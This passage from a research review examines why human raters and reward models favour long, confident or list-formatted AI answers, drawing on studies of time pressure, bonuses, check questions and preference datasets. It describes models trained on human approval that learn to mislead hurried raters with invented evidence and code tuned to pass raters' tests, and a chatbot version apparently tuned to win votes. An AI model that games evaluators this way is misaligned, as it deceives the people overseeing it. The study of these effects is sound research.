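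GPT-4's preference for length does not show why people favour it. A hurried person may rely on length even if GPT-4 prefers it for some other reason. GPT-4's preference may also partly come from Wu and Aji's prompt, which told the AI judges to consider the level of detail. Wu and Aji acknowledge that this instruction makes a lean towards length unsurprising.

A stronger objection is that AI judges learned from people. They were trained first on human writing, in which fuller answers may often be better, and then on human ratings. If hurried raters chose long answers, training could have passed that preference on, so an AI judge's preference for length might result from human time pressure.

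GPT-4 and Claude-1 agreed with each other far better (Cohen's kappa of 0.51, where 0 is chance) than either did with the crowd or the experts (0.09 to 0.14). The models could still have got their preferences from people, because a model trained on thousands of ratings learns something like the average rater's preferences, which can differ a lot from those of any one noisy individual.

Comparing the same model before and after training on human ratings would be more informative, as would training two judges, one on ratings from hurried people and one on ratings from unhurried people. If the preference for length came from rushed ratings, it should be weaker in the judge that was not trained on them. If it were equally strong in both, it would more likely come from human writing in general or a real preference for detail.

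Close reading takes effort as well as time, so an unpaid volunteer with a free afternoon may still not want to read 755 words closely. The results from people without deadlines are therefore evidence against time pressure as the only cause, but not against effort as a cause.

### When relying on length pays

In all the experiments on people, a surface feature, or a change that came with it, affected their judgments. The experiments don't show whether relying on the feature was worthwhile, because deliberately padding a text breaks any usual link between length and quality.

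The rater in the earlier example, with κ at 1 and the longer response better in 65% of pairs, would pick a padded response over an equally good one 82% of the time. The strategy behind this seemingly severe bias is optimal, given the rater's limited attention, for the pairs this rater usually judges. By the same calculation, a rater who believed the longer text was better in only about 57% of pairs would pick the padded version 64% of the time. The NeurIPS trial found an effect of this size, although the match is rough because its participants each rated a single review.

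The belief that longer reviews are better has some support. Goldberg and colleagues cite research that found the length of an article's reviews correlated with its later citations. Authors at a 2012 computer vision conference also rated longer reviews as slightly more helpful. But Goldberg and colleagues note that these ratings could reflect the same bias they detected in their own trial.

Hosking's experiment comes closer to answering the question, because the researchers checked the facts. Among those outputs, a confident tone did not indicate accuracy, so anyone who trusted it made worse judgments. Trusting it may still have made sense for the workers, who were paid the same whether or not they found the errors, as long as they passed the attention checks. But the errors they missed would hurt a developer who trained a model on their ratings.

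## Experiments that change raters' time, help or incentives

The cleanest way to test whether limited attention explains the preference for long or confident answers would be to show raters the same pairs of AI responses and randomly give some raters two minutes and others twenty. Searches of preprints found no experiment that randomly varied time or pay for people choosing between AI responses. The closest evidence comes from studies of people who judged single AI answers under a deadline, and of people who did other work with AI help.

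### Three minutes to check a long story

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave every rater a short time limit and varied the model rather than the time. To test whether training a model on human approval makes it right more often or only more convincing, they used two tasks with checkable answers.

One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The model chose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and argued for its choice. Raters saw the passage, the question, both answers and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. At average reading speed, that is enough time to read about 700 words, or less than a fifth of the passage. The other task used APPS, a set of programming problems. The model wrote a program, and raters had ten minutes to decide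 whether it worked. They could write and run their own test cases. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the dataset's tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

Wen and colleagues distinguish between the true reward (whether the output is correct), the human reward (whether a rater with limited time approves it) and the training reward (an automatic substitute for the rater). For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of arguments about such questions and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. They had no large set of human judgments for programs, so they ran a pilot to see how people checked them. People wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the team rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the dataset. This crude rule had a correlation of 0.59 with raters' verdicts, close to the 0.63 between one rater and another.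 Actual correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with those verdicts.

The raters were better prepared than most crowd workers. Thirty-five people with experience of close reading judged the answers, and ten students who knew Python judged the programs. The team had dropped ten other candidates for each group after a training round, for reasons such as low accuracy, carelessness and cheating. Raters earned $3 for a correct verdict on a question and $1.50 for a wrong one.

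Training barely changed how often the model was correct, but raters approved its outputs more often. The table shows how their verdicts changed, and its last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for such arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
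| Questions, reward model from Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

In the first row, raters judging the trained model were wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin.

Raters' comments suggest how the model misled them. Before training, it sometimes argued for one answer and then concluded with the other, which alerted raters. After training, it argued consistently for the wrong answer and invented evidence that looked more relevant. On one programming problem, the trained model's program passed all the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the dataset's. Its wrong programs were also harder to read, so raters who could not follow the code had to rely on their tests.

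Raters put at least as much effort into judging the trained model. They used the full three minutes on the questions whichever model they were judging. On the trained model's programs, they spent slightly longer (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied.

The raters' confidence is harder to interpret. They approved more of the trained model's wrong answers with full confidence, while for programs the increase was mainly in approvals at 75% confidence. The programming raters earned $9 for a correct verdict at full confidence and $4 at 75%, $1 for a wrong verdict at full confidence and $2 at 75%, and $2 for saying they were unsure. A rater with no idea whether a program worked could therefore expect $5 for claiming to be certain and $2 for answering "unsure". The team wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and it warns against reading the confidence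 levels as probabilities.

When the team used the same training method but rewarded true correctness instead, approval of wrong outputs rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

Every rater worked under a time limit, so we can't tell how many of their mistakes the limit caused. People without time limits established the correct answers to the QuALITY questions, but they aren't a comparison group because they did not judge the model's arguments. The limits were probably tight, because raters used all of the three-minute limit and about nine minutes of the ten-minute one. But a few more minutes might not have helped the programming raters much. The model had learned to pass the easy tests they wrote, so writing more of them would probably have made the raters more confident but not more accurate.

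### A dispute about the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found problems that the original paper does not mention. The software cut the QuALITY passages so short that, according to a check with GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were never given the passage. The policy could seldom work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so training could teach little except how to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues re-ran the original setup, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

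They then fixed the version that used Arena votes by giving the policy and the reward model the full passage, moving from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and adding step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they hid the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, so most of the gain seems to depend on access to the passage.

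They did not re-run the programming task but found that the software also cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and capped programs at 384 tokens. The cap could reward dense code, which might be why the trained model's programs were hard to read.

Wen's team replied that the missing information was part of the design, because real raters don't have time to check long articles either. This is a fair defence of the reward model, which stands in for a hurried rater, but a weaker defence of cutting the passages shown to the policy. The policy doesn't have a three-minute limit, and a developer would have no reason to hide the source from it.

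Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the experiment, and the flaws they found don't change its results. Raters with three minutes and the full passage approved 41% to 47% of the wrong answers even before the training, and 65% to 70% afterwards. The experiment is therefore still good evidence that a polished argument can mislead people on a deadline, but weak evidence that ordinary preference training would produce a model that makes such arguments. The repaired run suggests that a reward model built from quick public votes can push a policy towards the truth, as long as both the reward model and the policy can see the evidence.

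### More time on neighbouring tasks

Two experiments varied time pressure, though not for people comparing AI responses. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) scored how well people judged the relevance, trustworthiness and stance of sources. Participants with enough time did better on all three than those without (p < 0.001 for each). The reported statistics imply that time accounted for about 6% of the variation in overall scores not explained by other factors. Participants still made many bad judgments with enough time, averaging 44.3% on trustworthiness when they worked without AI.

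*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) had 28 participants make estimates in pathology with AI advice. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means following it completely, their reliance rose from 0.49 without time pressure to 0.55 with it (p = 0.005). Their confidence in their estimates was almost the same, at 3.65 out of 5 without pressure and 3.63 with it. If raters behave the same way, a developer can't identify rushed judgments by asking raters how confident they are.

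Both results are in the direction we would expect if attention takes effort. Neither shows how much of the preference for long or well-formatted answers would disappear if raters had more time, because judging a source or a piece of advice differs from comparing two chatbot replies.

### Paying people to be right

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest randomised test of a bonus, which made no meaningful difference to accuracy or to how many errors people caught. The 2,784 participants checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and planted errors in some. Half of the participants learned before starting that the most accurate 10% would get £0.75 on top of the £1.95 that everyone received.

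This is a weak test of whether higher stakes increase attention. For a participant with an average chance of winning, the bonus was worth 7.5 pence, about 4% of the basic pay. Beck and colleagues suggest that it may have been too small, that people may not have expected to reach the top 10%, or that they were already trying hard and were held back by the difficulty of the task. The types of error participants caught fit the last explanation, since a bonus doesn't help someone who has misunderstood a rule. Participants caught 82% of the planted errors that involved a wrong digit and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% when they had to apply the rules for which figures count, although those rules were at the bottom of every screen.

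A larger bonus worked better in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023). Accuracy was 3% higher among annotators who could earn £3 for accuracy on top of £4.50 than among those without the offer. This was also a labelling task and did not involve judging AI text. The paper recommends combining such a bonus with instructions written as clear rules.

Workers expect more from bonuses than these results support. In *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023), 73.0% of the Mechanical Turk workers surveyed said a bonus would make them try harder, and 49.3% said the same of higher regular pay. Some added that a bonus only motivates them if they trust the client to pay it. One said very high pay makes people rush to finish as many tasks as possible before other workers take them. If so, raising the fee per task could shorten the time spent on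 each judgment.

A bonus for good work also requires a way to recognise it, and most comparisons of AI responses have no agreed right answer. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, hid check questions with clear answers among ordinary ones. They asked 90 people to pick the safer of two responses in nine pairs, two of which were checks, and offered a bonus of half the basic pay for getting both checks right. For half of the group, the checks looked like any other pair. People who passed these checks chose the safer response in 92.2% of the remaining pairs, compared with 81.1% for people who failed. The other half got checks that told them which response to select. These separated careful from careless raters less well, with 90.3% for people who passed and 83.3% for people who failed.

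If both groups faced equally clear pairs and had no leans, the first two figures imply that β was about 1.7 times as high for the people who passed. Since information grows with the square of β, one of their choices on a close pair would provide nearly as much information as three from someone who failed. The experiment shows that checks can identify careful raters, but because everyone was offered the bonus, it does not show that bonuses make raters more careful.

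Liu and colleagues also show mathematically why a few checks have only a limited effect. A rater who is almost certain to pass loses little by making less effort, so effort falls towards the pass mark. The developer's loss from not being able to see effort then shrinks slowly as the number of checks increases. At the rate they derive, going from 25 checks to 100 would cut that loss by a factor of about 2.4.

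Check questions can also reward the habit that a developer wants to remove. Liu and colleagues chose theirs by taking the pairs on which a reward model was most certain. If that model favours length, the longer response will win some of those pairs mainly because it is longer, and raters who judge by length will pass. The paper suggests that experts should filter the questions afterwards, which would help if they read them closely. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes checking whether raters are consistent with themselves, because raters can reasonably differ from an expert. This should catch people who choose at random, but it would miss someone who always picks the longer response, since that person is perfectly consistent.

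### When help steers the judgment

Developers can also try to make each judgment easier. Wen and colleagues list ways AI could help raters, including breaking a task into parts, generating test cases, writing critiques and staging debates. They point out that researchers have seldom tested these methods on misleading errors, which raters most need help with. Any such help also gives the rater another persuasive text to read.

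*Bias in the Loop* tested whether people accept more AI suggestions when rejecting one takes slightly more work. Some participants only had to say that a suggestion was wrong, while others also had to enter the right figure. Those who had to enter a figure rejected fewer suggestions and let more errors through. They also rejected fewer correct suggestions, so their overall accuracy was no worse (68% against 66%, and a regression found no difference).

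The same thing could easily happen when developers ask raters to mark errors in a response or explain what is wrong with it, because a rater who finds nothing wrong finishes sooner. Developers would remove this incentive to report no errors if they asked for the same amount of work after either verdict, such as quoting the sentence that decided it.

People's opinions of AI mattered more than the bonus did. Participants who had reported a more favourable view of AI and automation a week earlier were less accurate and accepted more wrong suggestions. People treated the last seven suggestions the same way whether the first three had been all right or all wrong. Sceptics found more errors but also rejected more correct suggestions, so hiring them to review AI-written critiques would replace some mistakes with others.

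The timing of the help may matter too. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) compared people who saw an AI's recommendation before answering with people who saw it after giving a first answer. The first group worked faster but followed wrong recommendations more often, both with and without time pressure. This suggests showing raters a critique only after they have made a first choice, and recording both choices. The developer could then see how often critiques changed judgments, and experts could check whether a sample of those changes were improvements.

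Continuous access to a chatbot may also have reduced the benefit of extra time. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, participants with enough time who could use a chatbot throughout scored 34.0% on judging trustworthiness, about ten points below those without one. Those who had it only early scored 37.7%, and those who had it only late scored 39.0%. The researchers urge caution because the differences were small, but they suggest that people with constant access paid less attention to the sources' credibility.

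Splitting a judgment into parts does not guarantee that raters will look more closely. Crowd workers in Wu and Aji's experiment and in Hosking's missed serious errors even when asked about accuracy separately. Both groups worked quickly, so they may have only divided the same small amount of attention among more questions. A separate accuracy rating is more likely to help if raters also get more time or a source to check against.

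De Langis and colleagues proposed, but did not test, asking raters comprehension questions about the end of a response. The answers would show whether a rater had read the last paragraph, but not whether the rater had noticed an error in it, unless a question was about that error.

### A thousand quick labels or a hundred careful ones

All of these measures cost money, and a developer with a fixed budget has to give up some labels to pay for them. Suppose that the same sum buys 1,000 quick labels with β at 0.2 or 100 careful labels with β at 1. For close pairs, each label carries β²/4 units of information about the difference in value:

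- quick labels: 1,000 × 0.2² / 4 = 10 units
- careful labels: 100 × 1² / 4 = 25 units

The careful set has a tenth as many labels as the quick set but carries 2.5 times as much information. If all the labels were used to estimate the same difference, the typical error would be 0.32 with the quick set and 0.20 with the careful one.

More generally, the developer should buy the labels with the highest β² per pound. Here β is five times as high for a careful label as for a quick one, so a careful label is worth up to 25 quick ones but costs as much as ten. If pay is proportional to time, doubling the time for each judgment is worthwhile only if it more than doubles β², which means raising β by more than about 41%.

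The advantage of careful labels shrinks when the difference in value is large. If one response is better by 2, about 88% of careful raters choose it, so the developer learns little from each additional careful vote. The two sets then carry almost the same information (10.5 units against 9.6). Careful labels are most useful when the difference is small, and they also help when a bias towards longer responses could reverse the result.

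Suppose the shorter response is better by 0.5 and both groups lean towards the longer one by 0.2. Quick raters notice only a fifth of the quality difference, so their log-odds of choosing the longer response are 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and 52.5% of them choose it. With 1,000 quick votes, the longer response wins a majority about 94% of the time, and 10,000 votes would make this wrong result even more likely. Careful raters notice the full difference, which outweighs their lean towards length. Their log-odds are 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so only 42.6% choose the longer response, and with 100 votes the shorter one wins about 93% of the time.

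Xing argues that oversight methods help only if they raise β on the comparisons that matter, and that choosing more informative pairs can't make up for raters' lack of attention. The calculation leaves out one advantage of quick labels. A thousand of them can cover a thousand prompts, and a reward model trained on only a hundred prompts may generalise badly to the rest.

The values of β here are invented, and a developer would need real ones before choosing. It could estimate them in a pilot that gives raters pairs whose difference in value is already known, for example because experts have checked every claim, and randomly assigns time limits of 3, 10 and 30 minutes. Including pairs where the shorter response is better would let the developer estimate β separately from raters' preference for longer responses at each limit.

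## What preference datasets and trained reward models show

A developer who uses a public preference dataset usually cannot run such a pilot, because the raters finished long ago. The developer can only compare the responses that raters chose with the ones they rejected.

### How far raters lean towards length

Raters for HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset from which de Langis and colleagues drew their pairs, seem to prefer longer responses only slightly. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) found that chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of about three words. They do not say whether these lengths include the earlier turns of the conversation, which both responses share. If they do, the 16-character gap is still right, but it is a larger share of the text that raters were comparing.

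Raters can care about length even when the responses they choose are only slightly longer on average, because the average gap also depends on how much the responses in each pair differ in length. Suppose raters choose the longer response 60% of the time. If the two responses differ by 15 words, the chosen ones will be 3 words longer on average (0.6 × 15 − 0.4 × 15). If they differ by 150 words, the same 60% rate gives a gap of 30 words. Oprea and Bâra report that most pairs in HH-RLHF differ very little in length. The dataset also mixes ordinary requests with harmful ones, for which the better answer may be a short refusal, so preferences for longer and shorter responses could partly cancel out.

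Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, distinguish the preferences that a dataset can measure from those that its raters express. If the two responses in every pair are alike in some respect, the raters' choices cannot show what they prefer in that respect.

Counting raters' choices gives a better comparison than counting characters. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to mark which response in each pair showed more of a given trait, such as verbosity, and compared the marks with the raters' choices. Its measure, strength, equals the number of pairs in which raters picked the response with more of the trait, minus the number in which they picked the other, divided by the total number of pairs. If every pair had a clear winner and a clear difference in verbosity, a strength of 0.16 would mean that the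 more verbose response won 58 times in 100.

They applied it to 10,000 Chatbot Arena votes from the summer of 2024 and to MultiPref, a dataset in which two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo judged each of about 10,000 pairs of responses.

| Trait of the response | Arena voters | MultiPref experts | MultiPref non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.16 | 0.30 to 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
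| More structured formatting | 0.17 | 0.22 to 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More concise | −0.09 | −0.27 to −0.26 | −0.32 to −0.31 | −0.32 |

MultiPref raters preferred verbose responses about twice as strongly as Arena voters did. Part of that difference may come from the response pairs, since the measured strength rises when more pairs differ clearly in length. Arena voters also favoured responses that made more confident statements (0.10) and disfavoured those that acknowledged limitations or uncertainty (−0.05), but both effects were smaller than the one for length.

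Findeis and colleagues suggest that experts may rely less on simple rules than non-experts do. The experts' strengths are 12% to 16% lower for verbosity, formatting and formal language, which fits this suggestion, but a group that declared more ties or chose at random more often would show the same uniform drop. The experts still leaned towards length about five-sixths as strongly as the non-experts, so a lack of expertise cannot explain most of the non-experts' lean.

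### Features that predict choices

Gemini can only look for traits that someone has already thought of. Movva and colleagues instead derived their list of traits from the data. They converted each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then subtracted one response's numbers from the other's in each pair. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to describe each difference using about four of 32 features. A language model then examined pairs where a feature was strong and described that feature in words. A regression estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of being preferred, holding the difference in word count constant.

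They ran this on seven datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding. The table lists some of the features that concern confidence or format, with the change in win rate in percentage points. It covers HH-RLHF, the Arena votes, PRISM (largely conversations on contested topics), Community Alignment (whose raters also held conversations about values), and a set of Reddit comments ranked by votes.

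| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| Community Alignment | paragraphs instead of bullet points | −48 |
| HH-RLHF | uncertainty or deflection instead of a direct answer | −14 |
| Reddit | a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| PRISM | a definitive opinion instead of neutrality | −8 |
| PRISM | no personal opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |

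Raters preferred structured formatting to plain paragraphs in several datasets. Their preference for confidence was less consistent. Reddit users rewarded definitive answers, while PRISM raters marked down definitive opinions, though less than refusals to take any position. Findeis and colleagues found that PRISM raters, like Arena voters, favoured more confident statements. The two PRISM findings can both be right, because stating a fact confidently is different from taking a side on an issue such as abortion.

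The HH-RLHF feature is also hard to interpret because it covers both responses that admit to not knowing something and responses that dodge the question. A rater who rejected such a response may have done so because it was useless, not because it was honest.

Movva and colleagues also found that raters differ within a dataset. In Community Alignment, the choice between paragraphs and lists divided raters more than any other feature. Overall, raters strongly favoured lists, but an estimated 18% leaned towards paragraphs. If raters treated lists only as a sign of quality, those who judged similar pairs would mostly lean the same way, unless they disagreed about what lists signal. So at least some of the preference for formatting is probably taste.

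Other preferences reversed from one group to another. Flippant jokes raised a response's chance of winning on Reddit and the Arena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. If a developer pools these datasets to train one reward model, the choices will contradict each other, and what the model learns about jokes will depend on how many pairs came from each source.

### A valued feature or a clue

The 32 features describe raters' choices well, but they don't show why raters made them. Movva and colleagues say they cannot be sure that any feature affects people's preferences, and that a model can learn a feature even if it has no such effect.

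Movva and colleagues found that emphasising sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 points in Community Alignment. They read the pairs and found that the prompts had nothing to do with sustainability, so raters were apparently rejecting irrelevant answers. Hostility to environmental causes is an unlikely explanation, because three-quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model trained on these choices could still learn to mark down sustainability even when the user asks about it.

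*Reward Bias Substitution* defines a feature as spurious if it adds no information about a response's true value once we know the prompt and all the response's other features. Applying this definition requires the true value, which raters' choices don't supply. The paper adds that length can affect quality in several ways at once, so even correctly judging length to be relevant would not mean that every extra word helps.

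Adding more features to the regression helps only if they are measured well. Suppose raters respond to how complete an answer is and ignore its length, and that completeness and length have a correlation of 0.6. An AI annotator marks completeness, but half of the variation in its marks is error. A linear regression on the marks and length would give length about two-thirds as much weight as the marks (0.37 against 0.55 per standard deviation), because length helps predict the part of completeness that the marks miss.

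Arena voters' preference for factually correct responses had a strength of 0.11, compared with 0.16 for verbosity. Gemini can easily see which of two answers is more verbose, but it will sometimes misjudge which is more accurate, and those errors lower the figure for accuracy. The difference therefore doesn't show that voters care more about length than about truth.

For 5,000 pairs in Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues had a language model compare the rater's written reason with the features the autoencoder had found. At least one of the pair's four features matched the reason 60.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for four features chosen at random from those absent. The features are therefore related to what raters think they are judging. But a rater who used length as a shortcut might well write that the answer was more thorough, and might believe it.

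### What a length-only reward can reproduce

A reward model can pass on raters' preference for longer answers regardless of why they chose them. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tested how much of the gain from training came from length by replacing the reward model with a formula based only on length. The score, 1 − |length/target − 1|, is highest at a target length and falls as responses get shorter or longer than that.

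They ran the test on three sets of preferences. WebGPT contains human judgments of answers to open questions. Stack contains answers to technical questions, ranked by upvotes. RLCD used no human judges and contains dialogue responses that a model generated with instructions to be better or worse. For each set, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and compared its answers with those of the starting model, so a 50% win rate means no improvement.

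| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Length after training on the learned reward | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Win rate with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Length after training on the length-only reward | 118 | 252 | 98 |
| Win rate with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate when picking the longest of eight untrained answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

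The length-only formula did about as well as the learned reward model on all three datasets, but this does not show that judges simply wanted more words. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time, while answers from the policy trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Removing the penalty for drifting from the starting model produced longer answers (167 tokens) that did worse (53%). Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the policy reached its target length by being more descriptive. If so, length stood in for detail as long as training kept the policy close to ordinary writing.

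This experiment also used simulated judges, twelve annotators built on OpenAI's models, which Singhal and colleagues acknowledge may favour length themselves. The experiment is good evidence that the learned reward models added little to a length rule on this test, but it doesn't show whether human judges would have rated the two policies equally.

The reward scores support the same conclusion and don't depend on the simulated judges. Singhal and colleagues grouped responses by length into 20-token bands and measured how much the reward had risen within each band, where length could hardly change. Improvement within bands accounted for 2% of the total rise in reward on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where the starting answers were already close to the length limit and had less room to get longer.

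The preferences in all three datasets favoured longer answers only slightly, but the trained reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.55 to 0.72. The WebGPT reward model agreed with the raters on 61.5% of pairs. After Singhal and colleagues balanced the training data so that length no longer predicted the winner, agreement fell to 52.6%, close to chance, so the original model seems to have learned little besides length.

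### Rewriting one feature at a time

Testing whether reward models favour a feature more than people do requires comparing their preferences on pairs of answers that differ in little else. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) built such pairs for length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites, rather than a rewrite and the original, keeps side effects of rewriting from favouring either answer.

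Bharadwaj and colleagues had three people judge each of 100 pairs per feature and took the majority verdict. For every feature except vagueness, which had its own procedure, they hired people who had passed a screening test for AI work. They asked for close attention and a written justification, and paid $1 for a task of three to four minutes. De Langis and colleagues had paid less than a third of that per pair. Bharadwaj and colleagues then gave the same pairs to four reward models, all trained on a large collection of preference data called Skywork, and used Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges.

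Averaged over the five features, the correlation between a response having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model. The paper describes the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' preferences as of people's. This understates the difference, because the reward model favoured responses with more of these features while attentive people slightly favoured those with less.

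Lists were a large exception to the average. Models chose the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs, and Bharadwaj and colleagues report that people preferred it as often as the reward models did. If the three raters voted independently and were equally likely to pick the list, a majority for the list in about 90% of pairs means that each rater picked it about 80% of the time. These raters had been asked to read closely, and the two versions had nearly the same words, so they probably liked the list itself. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs.

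The evidence on length is less clear. The models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, clearly more often than people did. But in the paper's example, a short sentence on the benefits of exercise becomes a long one that also mentions jogging, a minimum of 30 minutes a day and the hormone cortisol. The longer version is wordier and more technical but also slightly more informative, so a judge who preferred it was not necessarily rewarding padding.

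Some of the disagreement also comes from noise in the human votes. People split about evenly on sycophancy, so the majority of three votes is close to random on many pairs and no model could match it reliably. The disagreement of about 40% on that feature is therefore weak evidence about the reward models. This does not apply to the AI judges, which chose the sycophantic answer 75% to 85% of the time.

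### How a small imbalance grows

Bharadwaj and colleagues traced the preferences back to a sample of 2,500 pairs from the training data. When only one of the two responses used a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

A rate of 54.4% corresponds to a score gap of 0.18. If a reward model learns exactly that gap, it will always rank an answer with jargon above one that is otherwise identical, because the ranking depends only on which score is larger. So a reward model that learned the raters' choices accurately can still have a rate of 100% on matched pairs. Some of the difference between people and models in this experiment comes from counting rankings in this way.

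The size of the reward gaps affects what the policy learns. With λ at 0.1, the ideal policy would multiply the odds of using jargon by about 6 and the odds of using a list by about 600. *Reward Bias Substitution* points out that two reward models can rank every pair the same way and still produce different policies. Counting how often a reward model prefers longer answers therefore gives only a rough idea of how long the policy's answers will become.

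The jargon result does show a failure of the reward model itself. In the training data, raters chose responses with jargon slightly more often, but people who saw jargon on its own tended to reject it. The most likely reason is that jargon in ordinary responses accompanies something raters do want, such as expertise. A reward model can learn to favor either one from the raters' choices, and jargon is easier to detect.

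The same thing could happen with length, even if every rater checked each answer thoroughly. If longer answers are more often right, a reward model that can't check the facts will learn to rely on length, as a hurried rater does, and will score longer answers higher even in pairs where the raters would have noticed that the longer answer was wrong.

Another explanation is that hurried raters produced the Skywork labels and the reward models learned to reproduce them accurately, while the people in the experiment were more attentive. The length data count against this, because human preferences in the training sample correlated with length about as strongly as the attentive raters' preferences did, yet the reward models favoured length more. This comparison is loose because the sample is small and the responses in the training data differ in many ways. For lists, reward models and attentive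 people agree, so there may be no error to explain.

If part of the preference for length arises inside the reward model, paying raters to spend more time will not remove all of it. Even careful labels show only which answer won, and long answers would still win more often wherever they are usually better, so the reward model could still learn to favour length. Developers would also need pairs in which the longer answer is clearly worse, or a reward model that can detect the errors that make it worse.

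### Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena

Around the time Meta released its open-weights model Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025, Chatbot Arena was collecting votes on a different version that Meta had submitted, named Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. This version had many of the traits that Arena votes had rewarded, and some users noticed that it behaved differently from the released model.

The experimental version is no longer available, but the Arena team published a set of its responses. Findeis and colleagues gave the same prompts to the public model and had Gemini mark which answer in each pair showed more of each trait. Here the strength measures how consistently the experimental version showed more of the trait, so a strength of 1 would mean it showed more in every pair.

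| Trait | Strength |
|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.97 |
| More bold and italic text | 0.96 |
| More enthusiastic tone | 0.95 |
| More active engagement with the user | 0.95 |
| More formal language | −0.37 |
| Follows the requested output format more strictly | −0.14 |
| Acknowledges limitations or uncertainty more | −0.03 |

The Arena version was wordier in at least 97% of pairs. It was also somewhat worse at following the requested format. The two versions expressed nearly the same amount of uncertainty, so if Meta tuned the Arena version to win votes, it did so through length, formatting and warmth rather than greater confidence.

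In the previous summer's data, Arena voters favoured verbosity and formatting most. Enthusiasm was not among the top five traits, but voters could still have favoured it, since the older models in that sample may not have differed much in enthusiasm.

The Arena team added an optional control for formatting and length to its leaderboard in August 2024 and a similar control for sentiment in April 2025. Findeis and colleagues list both among the changes that addressed weaknesses in the ranking, but they do not link the sentiment control to Llama 4. Their comparison covers the text of the responses, not the votes, so we can't use it to work out how many of the experimental version's wins came from its length and how many from its tone.

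## Which of these preferences a reward model should learn

Whether the wordier Arena version of Llama 4 Maverick was a better assistant depends partly on why voters favoured wordy answers. Even if the developer knew all the voters' reasons, it would still have to decide which preferences the reward model should learn, because a rater can judge sensibly in the little time they have and still produce a label that the developer should not train on.

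### A sensible guess and an empty label

In the earlier pool, where the longer response is better in 65% of pairs, reading may take a rater so much effort that their best strategy is to pick the longer response without reading either one. The rater has done nothing wrong, but the developer can count words without hiring anyone. Once the developer knows which response is longer, this rater's choice gives no further information about which is better.

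Adding more raters of the same kind doesn't help. Ten of them would all choose the longer response, and Bradley-Terry training would widen the score gap as far as it could, even though the longer response would still have a 65% chance of being better.

A rater with an information cost of 1 reads a little, so their choices give some information about which response is better. The developer starts with a 65% chance that the longer response is better. A vote for the longer response raises that chance to 73%, and a vote for the shorter one lowers it to 27%. In log-odds, these are shifts of 0.38 and 1.62. The vote against the rater's default moves the estimate over four times as far, but Bradley-Terry training gives both votes the same weight.

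The target of training is deliberative value, which Xing ties to the criterion the developer intends. A theory of attention can describe how far a rater's choice falls short of that target, but it can't determine what the target should include, such as whether ease of reading counts.

### Whose time counts

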